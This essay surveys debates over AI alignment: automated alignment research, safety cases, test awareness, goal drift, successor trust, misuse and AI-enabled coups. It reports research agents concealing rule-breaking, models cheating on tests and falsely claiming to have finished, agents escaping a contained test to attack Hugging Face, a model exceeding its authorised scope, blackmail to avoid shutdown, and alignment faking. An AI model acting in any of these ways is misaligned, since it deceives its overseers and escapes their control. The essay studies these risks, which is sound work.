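Gradual progress would also let each generation of systems help align the next. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has long favoured this plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI can do much of the work because judging research is easier than producing it. In a later post, *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.

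Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this plan at Anthropic. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model (about 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes, checked its score and tried again.

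The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, although its ordinary average would have been 0.53. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities.

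For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and improved behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that a separate auditing agent ran. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. The price difference is easier to interpret, since an agent costs about $4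 an hour and a researcher about $150.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released version's alignment scores. This test is closer to one frontier system aligning another, but the scores covered only the same ten failures.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents had concealed a rule-breaking step so that their method would pass review. The 2.4 percent can't include any cheating that agents concealed successfully.

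The researchers chose failures that people already know how to measure, which they contrast with harder work such as overseeing a system more capable than its overseers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the harder work is where the plan could fail, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They are most worried about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. If the research failed to find a solution, people would at least know not to proceed.

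Many judgements in alignment research have no clear test of correctness, and people may be systematically bad at them. One such judgement is whether a system that scores well for honesty will be honest when the stakes are high. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light. Physicists corrected this mistake through experiments, but developers might learn of a mistake about alignment only after deploying a dangerous system.

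An agent's errors may be harder to notice than a human's. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being studied that it is in a test.

### Safety cases and shared errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Under Leike's plan, agents would increasingly write the safety case for the next generation of agents. Bowkis and colleagues think such a case could be wrong even if every piece of research in it is sound, because the pieces may share an assumption.

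Suppose a misaligned system has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. But suppose all five rely on the system being unable to tell that it is being tested, and there is a 5 percent chance that it can tell and will therefore pass them all. Its chance of passing all five is then about 5 percent, or 5,000 times as high. Adding a hundred more tests that rely on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

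Automated research could make this problem worse, since copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Leike suggests having agents repeat the most interesting results many times, which would remove random errors but not shared ones. A commenter under his post added that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. People also can't easily check the doubtful judgements separately, since even writing code for an experiment involves dozens of small judgements.

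In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, proposes basing the argument for safety on the training process. If people can no longer tell whether a finished system is aligned, they need to be confident beforehand that its training will not produce misalignment. He expects the strongest evidence to come from "model organisms", models that researchers make misaligned on purpose. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether a training method fixes it. This safety case could still fail if the fault in the real system differs from the ones researchers thought to create.

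### Models that recognise tests

Some models can already recognise tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

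However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its actions have real consequences.

Leike, however, reports that Anthropic removed a set of training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and that the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well mainly to impress its testers, we would expect lower awareness to make its behaviour worse. Leike's best guess is that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the real progress. He adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

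According to Hubinger, the misaligned models that researchers have found so far are easy to catch because they state their bad intentions in their written reasoning and hide them poorly. He expects that more capable models will probably hide them better. He sees more promise in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clear that it can get better at not thinking about what it is doing.

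### Failures in use

Today's models also misbehave in ways that don't require elaborate deception. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The figures measure different behaviours, so they can't be used to rank the models.

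Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports similar behaviour in ordinary research use. On hard tasks that a program can't easily check, models often make sloppy or incomplete work look good. In long projects they also cheat fairly often, without making this clear in their reports. This is compatible with the progress Leike describes, because his audits mostly test for dramatic misconduct, such as helping criminals or harming people to avoid shutdown. But work that only looks finished may be the more serious fault for a plan that relies on AI to do alignment research.

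The attack on Hugging Face also began as a test. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Testing one agent at a time might never have revealed this behaviour. The first step of Yudkowsky's argument assumes that developers can tell in advance where a failure will be harmless. The incident also weakens that assumption, because OpenAI had meant the test to be contained and it harmed another company.

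*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Those who see alignment as ordinary engineering can say that the tests caught the problem before release. But the Hugging Face agents had also gone beyond the scope of their task, and two months later OpenAI's new model had the same problem. A failed alignment test is usually more informative than a passed one, because a system has an obvious reason to fake good behaviour and seldom any reason to fake bad behaviour.

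### Increasingly solvable, or untouched

Leike was nervous in early 2025 because developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on tests or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. By November, automated audits found Claude Opus 4.5 far better aligned than the models from May, and models from OpenAI and Google had improved too. Simple remedies had worked, and blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost nothing, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, after Anthropic added some targeted training. Leike concludes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

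Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human, and would probably choose Claude's. But he thinks researchers have mostly not yet met the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard. Humans can still read and judge what the models do. The main one of these problems they have met is that models sometimes behave well for the wrong reasons, and he thinks they have seen only the easy version of it.

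In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the risk of catastrophe from three sources. He gave 5 to 10 percent to the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, and has since lowered this to between 1 and 5 percent. He gave 10 to 15 percent to reinforcement learning that accidentally brings out a misaligned persona, one of the many characters a model can imitate. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* gives an example of a persona emerging unexpectedly, in which a model trained on archaic bird names answered in Victorian prose. Hubinger worries that smarter models will stop imitating the robots of science fiction and start imitating what they think a real superintelligence would be like.

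Hubinger's largest estimate, 20 to 25 percent, was for reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering money and influence, and doing them well may require a coherent agent with long-term goals. If those goals are wrong, the agent has a reason to pretend to be aligned so that developers don't change them. Once it pretends successfully, it earns the same reward whatever its goals are, so training no longer corrects them. He wrote in late 2025 that developers were not yet doing much training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

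Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their arguments might suggest. Leike also calls aligning a superintelligence an unsolved problem. He writes that work on today's models is "on easy mode", and that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Hubinger also wants AI to do most of the research eventually. But he thinks people might have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust an automated researcher, and that a race between companies might leave that researcher too little time.

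Leike answers that people can understand the work of a system that does research at a human level, and that such a system could align a superintelligence if humans could. That seems right if the system has enough time and its work is honest, but its ability doesn't guarantee either condition. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try, and that even more effort would probably reduce it further.

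### Why the same evidence moves people differently

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) argues that both camps are reasoning well, but about different systems. In his view, people thinking carefully about superintelligence have good reason to expect it to be ruthless unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough, while people thinking carefully about current language models have good reason to think that present techniques are adequate and may remain so.

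He can believe both because he expects superintelligence to choose actions by their outcomes, whereas language models get nearly all their ability from imitating people, as he also argues in *Foom & Doom 2*. If he is right, good behaviour in language models is weak evidence that superintelligence will behave well.

Let w be the chance that superintelligence will resemble today's models, a the chance that it will be safe if it does, and b the chance that it will be safe if it doesn't. Then

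chance of safety = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose good experimental results raise the probability that alignment research alone is enough from 50% to 80% if findings on today's systems hold for much stronger ones, and leave it unchanged if they don't. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the findings hold should raise their overall estimate by 27 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% should raise it by only 3, even though both fully accept the results.

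Byrnes discussed this in February 2026 with Liron, the host of the interview show *Doom Debates*. Liron had been using a coding agent and found that it was very capable but would still stop and wait for instructions. This made him slightly more optimistic, because he had expected even simple tasks to make a capable agent try to control everything around it. Byrnes accepted Liron's description of the agent but kept his estimate of the chance of doom at about 90 percent.

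Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to use today's models as direct evidence that alignment is completely unsolved. The models are kind and obedient in some situations and hostile or strange in others, which suggests that later ones might be dangerous but not that they must be. He also criticises those who work on language models, repeating his argument that endless learning from results would gradually remove the kindness that models learned from people.

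*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives another reason to discount good behaviour. Its author trusts current models mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. Someone could therefore agree with Leike about how superintelligence will be built and still learn little from the fact that today's models haven't tried to take over.

### What would count as evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call their paper *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a complaint that anyone using the single-attempt argument has to answer. If every good result is irrelevant because the system wasn't yet dangerous, no result could count against the argument until it was too late. But people who distrust extrapolation can still say which results would change their minds, because some experiments come much closer than others to the situation they fear.

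Successful predictions would be good evidence that results will hold for stronger systems. Researchers could write down how a much larger model, or one trained in a new way, will behave in untested situations, and then check. The methods of Chen and colleagues worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. If similar methods kept working without adjustment at 50 and then 500 times the size, it would be more reasonable to expect them to work on the next model too.

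Testing Hubinger's concern would take a different experiment. One team could use long, realistic tasks to train a model that hides a bad goal, and a second team could try to find and remove the goal without being told what it was. If the second team succeeded repeatedly, including with models that had not detected the test, that would be evidence about the kind of failure Hubinger fears most. It would not change Byrnes's view much unless the models had also gained their abilities mainly by learning from outcomes rather than by imitating people.

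Extrapolation would be harder to justify if faults that developers had fixed came back in more capable models, or if behaviour reliably got worse as models became less aware of tests. The plan to automate alignment research would be harder to justify if AI-produced safety findings passed expert review and later turned out to be wrong. A few such cases would matter more than many benchmark successes, because they would show that the people checking the work can be fooled.

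Even the best of these results would leave some uncertainty, since no experiment can give a system a real opportunity to take over the world. A reliable theory can sometimes make up for a missing test. Nobody had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11, but engineers knew that the laws of motion would be the same there. Alignment researchers have no comparably reliable theory of how a system's goals will change as it becomes more capable. Such a theory could make the first time a system has a real opportunity to take over much less risky, though it might still be wrong in the conditions researchers couldn't test.

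## Whether an aligned system would stay aligned

A superintelligence that is aligned when its developers switch it on will presumably run for a long time, learn from experience, repair itself and perhaps build better versions of itself. Any of these could change its goals. Keeping a system aligned is also a task for alignment research, so this is a residual risk only if no amount of research could make it small enough.

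### How small risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance of a failure in a given year if none has happened before. If an aligned system has a 1 percent hazard rate for a catastrophic loss of alignment, its chance of getting through 100 years without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent, the chance is about 90 percent for 100 years, but only about 37 percent for 1,000. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of failure approaches 100 percent over time.

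The rate might fall, though. If it starts at 1 percent and drops by a tenth each year, the yearly risks have a finite total, even if they continue for ever:

1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 10%

If the yearly risks that an aligned system will fail add up to 10 percent over all time, its chance of never failing is about 90 percent. Failure is certain in the long run only if the total grows without limit, and even then it may take a very long time. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. This total has no limit, so the system is certain to fail someday, but it still has about an 80 percent chance of lasting five billion years. An argument that every aligned system must eventually fail therefore matters little unless it also shows how soon.

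Some of the risk may also come from not knowing what kind of system we have. Suppose the annual hazard rate is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The risk in the first year is 1 percent, as before, but the chance of surviving a century is 57 percent rather than 37 percent. Each safe year would be evidence that the rate is zero.

The same arithmetic applies to rare failures over many actions. If a system makes a billion decisions a day and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, it has a 69 percent chance of getting through a year without one and less than a 3 percent chance of getting through ten. For a 90 percent chance of getting through a century, the risk per decision would have to be about 3 in a quadrillion, which nobody could confirm by testing. But this assumes that every decision carries the same independent risk. Most decisions couldn't cause a catastrophe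 even if they were wrong, and a careful system could check the few dangerous ones far more thoroughly.

### Drift in systems that keep learning

Existing AI agents can lose their good behaviour as they learn. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports experiments in which agents based on language models shifted from aligned to self-serving behaviour. In some cases an agent tried a selfish strategy, benefited from it and repeated it. In others the strategy spread through a group because agents imitated one another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, reports that self-training makes models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, and that stored experiences can override the models' original constraints.

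These results show that good behaviour at launch doesn't guarantee good behaviour later when a system learns from whatever is rewarded. They leave open how well a system would resist drift if it understood the problem and was trying to prevent it.

Researchers are also working on ways to detect drift. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical properties of a model's answers as the model improves itself, and uses a calibration phase to set how much change to allow. Such a method could miss a change in goals that doesn't yet affect the answers.

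Small changes to a system's values can add up unnoticed if developers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose each of 100 updates moves the values by one unit. The system typically ends up about 10 units from where it started if the updates push in random directions, and 100 units away if they all push the same way. Comparing each version with the original would reveal this drift, if developers can measure those values at all.

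### Substrate-needs convergence

According to Landry and Ellen's theory of substrate-needs convergence, changes in a superintelligence would all push towards growth, and nothing could stop them. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon for computers or carbon-based cells for people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to machinery that forms a fully self-sufficient ecosystem, so it doesn't cover a system that needs people to supply its parts and power.

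Will Petillo sets out the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without taking a position on whether it is true. Imagine that an aligned superintelligence runs mines, power stations and robot factories around the world for people's benefit. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

1. The machinery keeps changing, because it has to learn, repair itself and replace parts. Even a superintelligence can't foresee all the effects, since its sensors are limited and its models simplify the world.
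2. Some changes happen to help components last or spread. For example, an update might make one factory order more spare parts than it needs. It then breaks down less often, so other factories copy its software.
3. Components of this kind become more common, whatever goals the system began with, much as natural selection favours organisms that reproduce.
4. No controller can correct enough of these changes to preserve the system's goals.
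5. The conditions that suit machines don't suit living things. Making silicon wafers, for instance, takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person.
6. Self-sufficient machines have a competitive advantage over living things, so they gradually make the Earth uninhabitable.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen describes the process as a feedback loop in which some of the machinery's effects on its surroundings help maintain or copy the hardware that caused them.

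People also damage the environment in pursuit of growth, but Petillo argues that, unlike machines, they need the environment to survive and so have a reason to stop. An aligned system's concern for people would still give it a reason to stop, so the argument depends on showing that this concern can't last.

### Whether control must always fall short

Petillo and several commenters agree that the main point of dispute is the claim that a superintelligence would always need more control to preserve its goals than any system can have. Petillo says proving this is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a proponent replied that the argument takes long conversations to convey and did not provide a link.

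To support the theory, such a proof would have to show that components favouring growth spread faster than any possible controller could remove them. In a simple model, one component in a million favours growth, and such components become 1 percent more common each year relative to the others. They will make up half of the total after about 1,400 years. But if a controller also removes 2 percent of them each year, they become rarer. Even if one in a million ordinary components turns into this kind every year, their share levels off at about 1 in 10,000.

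One reason to expect that an aligned system would not stay aligned is that a controller removes the components it catches, while those it misses remain and multiply. Petillo compares them to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys, but some of which resist it and kill the patient. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than an immune system at catching such components because of its intelligence, or worse because of its size and complexity.

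Petillo also points to chaos. A gas is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, a superintelligence couldn't foresee the effects of its actions. But control often doesn't require a forecast. Nobody can predict the weather a year from now, yet a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees because it measures the temperature and responds. Such feedback works only if the controller can detect a problem in time to correct it, and the proponents doubt that it could detect changes nobody thought to look for.

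They add that a more intelligent system has more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Engineers usually deal with this by dividing a machine into modules that can affect one another in only a few ways. A superintelligence could do the same, though this might reduce its performance.

Error correction is another reply. Suppose a system stores three copies of its goal, and each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. If the system uses the majority value, it gets a given bit wrong about three times in a million, or about once in a hundred million with five copies. More copies and more frequent checks can make accidental corruption as unlikely as anyone wants.

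Proponents accept that error correction works well for bits, but say an error is much harder to define at higher levels. A system might store the instruction "keep people healthy" perfectly for a thousand years while its idea of health changed as it learned. This objection is stronger than the one about random damage, because extra copies of the instruction wouldn't prevent the change. It is also the ordinary problem of specifying and checking a goal. That problem may be very hard, but nobody has shown that it gets harder faster than a superintelligence gets better at solving it.

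A commenter suggested that the supposed proofs rely on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising don't need infinite time, or timescales too long to matter. Landry has spoken of a few hundred years. But neither Petillo's summary nor the discussion under it derives a hazard rate, and without one, we can't tell from the theory whether the danger would arise in our grandchildren's lifetimes or billions of years from now.

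The remaining reply concerns a single dominant system with no rivals to force it to grow. Such a system could decide which components to build and copy. Petillo answers that the theory treats even a single superintelligence as a population of components, which selection can act on. But selection needs components that pass on their differences. The tyres on a fleet of buses vary as they wear, but they don't evolve, because worn tyres don't make new tyres. If a central factory built every part from a checked design, most faults would disappear when the part wore out. Software that learns and spreads between machines is more like a living population, so the system would have to control the copying of that software most strictly.

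Commenters also pointed out that an aligned superintelligence could read the argument and, if convinced, remain dependent on people for some essential part, limit its own learning or shut itself down. Petillo replied that by the time a widely deployed system noticed the problem, shutting down might favour the components that were hardest to switch off. He also thought that if one system held back, somebody would build another that didn't. Petillo's first point is a reason for the system to act early, and his second is about competition rather than a loss of alignment.

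The theory is right that a safe system must remain safe as it grows and changes, but no one has proven that building such a system is impossible.

### Why a system might guard its goals

A doctor who cares about her patients would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to them, because she would judge the drug by what she cares about now. Bostrom expected goal-directed systems to guard their goals for the same kind of reason. Although this gives a misaligned system a reason to resist correction, it also gives an aligned one a reason to look for drift in its goals and repair it. A more capable system should be better at finding and repairing drift. This is the main reason to think the hazard rate would fall over time.

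An aligned system isn't guaranteed to stay aligned, because *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* may be right that an agent can give up its goals without being irrational. But that doesn't mean agents will tend to do so. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the system down early makes success less likely by definition. The same seems true of losing the goal halfway through.

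A system that wants to keep its goals may also be unable to. It could protect a goal that was stored separately from everything it learned. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences can change them without anyone noticing. A trained network may be similar, and if so, it would have to find out what its goals were before it could protect them.

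Goal preservation could also make mistakes permanent. If developers got the goal slightly wrong, a system that resisted changes to it would also resist correction of the error. A corrigible system would have to preserve its willingness to accept correction while letting people change its other goals.

### Trusting a smarter successor

The most drastic change a system could make is to build a more intelligent replacement. It couldn't check the replacement's decisions in advance, because it would have to be as intelligent as the replacement to predict them all. The system would need some general reason to trust decisions it can't foresee, a problem that *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls Vingean reflection.

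Suppose a system acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will do the same. Before handing over control, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same rules of proof, the system has to show that its own rules never prove anything false.

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving that everything it can prove is true. The theorem applies to any rules of proof strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such rules can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof, they can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including both "this action is safe" and "this action is not safe", which would make its proofs worthless.

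*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the problem much easier if the successor may think but not act. The original system can then judge each proposal individually, rather than approving all of the successor's future judgements in advance. But this loses some of the benefit of a smarter successor, because the less intelligent system must approve every action.

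Trusting the successor without a reason leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a system has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it trusts that a later version will press the button, so it doesn't press it itself, and the button is never pressed.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and presents two logics that avoid the problem. But a safe handover requires more than a consistent way to reason about oneself. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a good-enough outcome. It adds that a system building a separate agent also has to give that agent the right values, which is the original alignment problem again.

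A system could settle for strong evidence instead of proof, as people do when they hire someone more skilled than themselves. Each handover would then carry some risk. As with the yearly risks, failure is certain in the long run unless the risk falls fast enough from one handover to the next.

The risk would fall if the ability to check a successor grew faster than the difficulty of checking it. Nobody has good evidence about whether this would happen for systems more intelligent than people. But an aligned system could stop building successors when it was no longer confident that the next one would be aligned, unless stopping would put it at too great a disadvantage against competing systems.

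## Harms that remain when each system does what it is told

If alignment research made every AI system permanently aligned, people could still use these systems to kill one another or seize power. Even if nobody meant any harm, the systems could make people unnecessary to the institutions that now look after them, or together cause damage that no single system would cause alone.

### Knowledge that serves any purpose

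Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to help design and release a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Their attacks with nerve gas and other weapons killed dozens of people, far fewer than they had hoped. A superintelligence could give a similar group the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

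A system that helps the cultist is aligned with its user. Developers have had some success building systems that refuse, but Nielsen doubts that refusal can hold everywhere. One reason is that a deep understanding of nature is "dual use", meaning it serves both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons. Großmann cites a related 2026 result by Mattsson and co-authors. In their model, if an AI can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second.

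People can also remove safeguards. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that for a few hundred dollars they could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Armies may also want systems without safeguards, as may idealists who think no truth should be off limits. Nielsen thinks such systems are easier to build than ones with safeguards, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while safeguards depend on a shifting social consensus.

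It isn't enough for most systems to refuse harmful requests. If 50 developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of an unrestricted version, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 40 percent.

### Whether there is a recipe for ruin

How much this matters depends on what there is to discover. Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90 percent of people. He takes the idea from Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, which is somewhat weaker because it allows the technology to be expensive and difficult to make, and because Bostrom expects it to devastate civilisation only if the world's ability to prevent destructive acts stays as limited as it is now.

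Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, but there are candidates. One is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* in 2024 and gave up the work. Another candidate is a very simple nuclear bomb, which Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, believed was possible. The difficulty of getting the nuclear material may be all that has kept people from building one.

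Nielsen uses the example of fire to argue that immense destruction can be cheap, contrary to what many people feel. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, and in 2014 fires caused about $55 billion in losses in the United States, even though the country spent $273 billion on protection against them. But no arsonist has ever burned down a country, which supports his critics. Nielsen admits that he can't prove the vulnerable world hypothesis. An acquaintance whose judgement he respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and neither could persuade the other.

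He says the best sceptical response is that society will defend itself with the help of aligned systems. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and design vaccines. He expects this to work well in the short term, but he fears that new weapons could later arrive faster than institutions can respond, and that some simple weapons may be very hard to defend against.

Defenders would probably have a head start. Nielsen thinks the first superintelligence is likely to be extremely expensive, so governments and large companies would have one before any cult did, though he expects cheap ones to follow. A two-year lead might be long enough to repair most of the world's important software but not to put air filters in every public building. I don't think anyone can confidently predict which side would win, because that depends on undiscovered facts about biology and physics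 and on how people use the time.

This danger doesn't require a goal-directed system. A system that only answered questions would pose it if its answers were good enough. It might not require a superintelligence either, since a system that was outstanding at biology and mediocre at everything else could still help the cultist. Nielsen makes the same objection to raising human intelligence, because more intelligent people would also be more likely to find a recipe for ruin.

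### Whether alignment research makes the danger worse

Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work has increased the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and that success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen argues that companies will always pay for this kind of safety because customers want systems that do as they are told, but that companies have much less reason to pay for protection against dangerous technologies in general. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

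Alignment research that speeds up AI development raises the overall risk of disaster only if the harm from having less time to prepare defences outweighs the benefit of better alignment. Suppose that without the research there is a 20 percent chance of disaster from misaligned systems and, if that doesn't happen, a 10 percent chance of disaster from misuse. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Now suppose the research cuts the first risk to 5 percent but doubles the second to 20 percent, because superintelligence arrives before defences are ready. The chance of avoiding both rises to 76 percent. If the second risk tripled instead, the chance of avoiding both would fall to 66.5 percent. The history of RLHF shows that alignment work can speed up AI development, but we can't infer from it which of these cases is closer to the truth.

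Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, alignment is the goal, because everything then depends on what that system does. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of making the system safe, and that companies would probably supply that part anyway.

### Power for whoever gives the orders

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They failed partly because soldiers from an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building. Would-be dictators have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and run ministries, and those people can refuse.

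Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove it. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Forethought, the research group that published the report, lists three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace staff with an AI workforce loyal only to them.
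- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, which would remain as the systems spread through the army and government.
- A few people could have exclusive access to systems that are better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, each of whom is 90 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5 percent. If the plotters replace the officers with 50 copies of an AI system that does whatever they say, the chance is 100 percent. In practice a coup can survive a few refusals, but the example shows why it matters which orders the system will refuse. If it has learned to reject unlawful orders, all 50 copies will reject them.

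If alignment means only obedience, improving it increases the danger of an AI-enabled coup, because plotters need systems they can rely on. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* joked that if AI took over a country for someone and then handed them power, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter also thinks a coup would make it easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, since the plotters would have to trust the systems with power and couldn't easily use people to keep them in check.

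Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make rules against such misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Sharing the most capable systems makes it harder for one group to gain exclusive power, but it also gives more people access to any recipe for ruin.

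In the report's scenario, the system has to outperform people at the skills needed to seize power, but not at nearly everything. It also needs something close to goal-directedness, because a system doing the work of an army or a ministry has to find ways round obstacles. The person giving the orders sets the goal, so the system needs no goals of its own. The plotters might not want to kill anyone, but a dictator who never had to fear a mutiny or a strike could be very hard to remove.

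### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well, partly because they needed people to function. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this would change if machines could provide everything people now contribute. The result, which the paper calls gradual disempowerment, could happen without a coup or rebellion.

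These harms might begin in the economy. A company that keeps its human staff when machines are cheaper will lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays 60 of that in wages, and AI then makes it ten times as large while wages fall to 2 percent of the total, or 20. People who live on wages would be much poorer. They could still do well if they owned shares or if the state taxed the AI companies on their behalf. If ordinary people received a tenth of the new total, they would have as much as the whole economy used to produce. But they would depend on property and tax laws that they could no longer defend by withholding their labour.

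Culture could change in a similar way. Today an idea survives only if people pass it on, which somewhat limits how harmful to them it can be. If AI systems write most of the news, stories and songs and provide much of people's company, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the organisations that run the systems. People might come to see human control of important decisions as old-fashioned or irresponsible.

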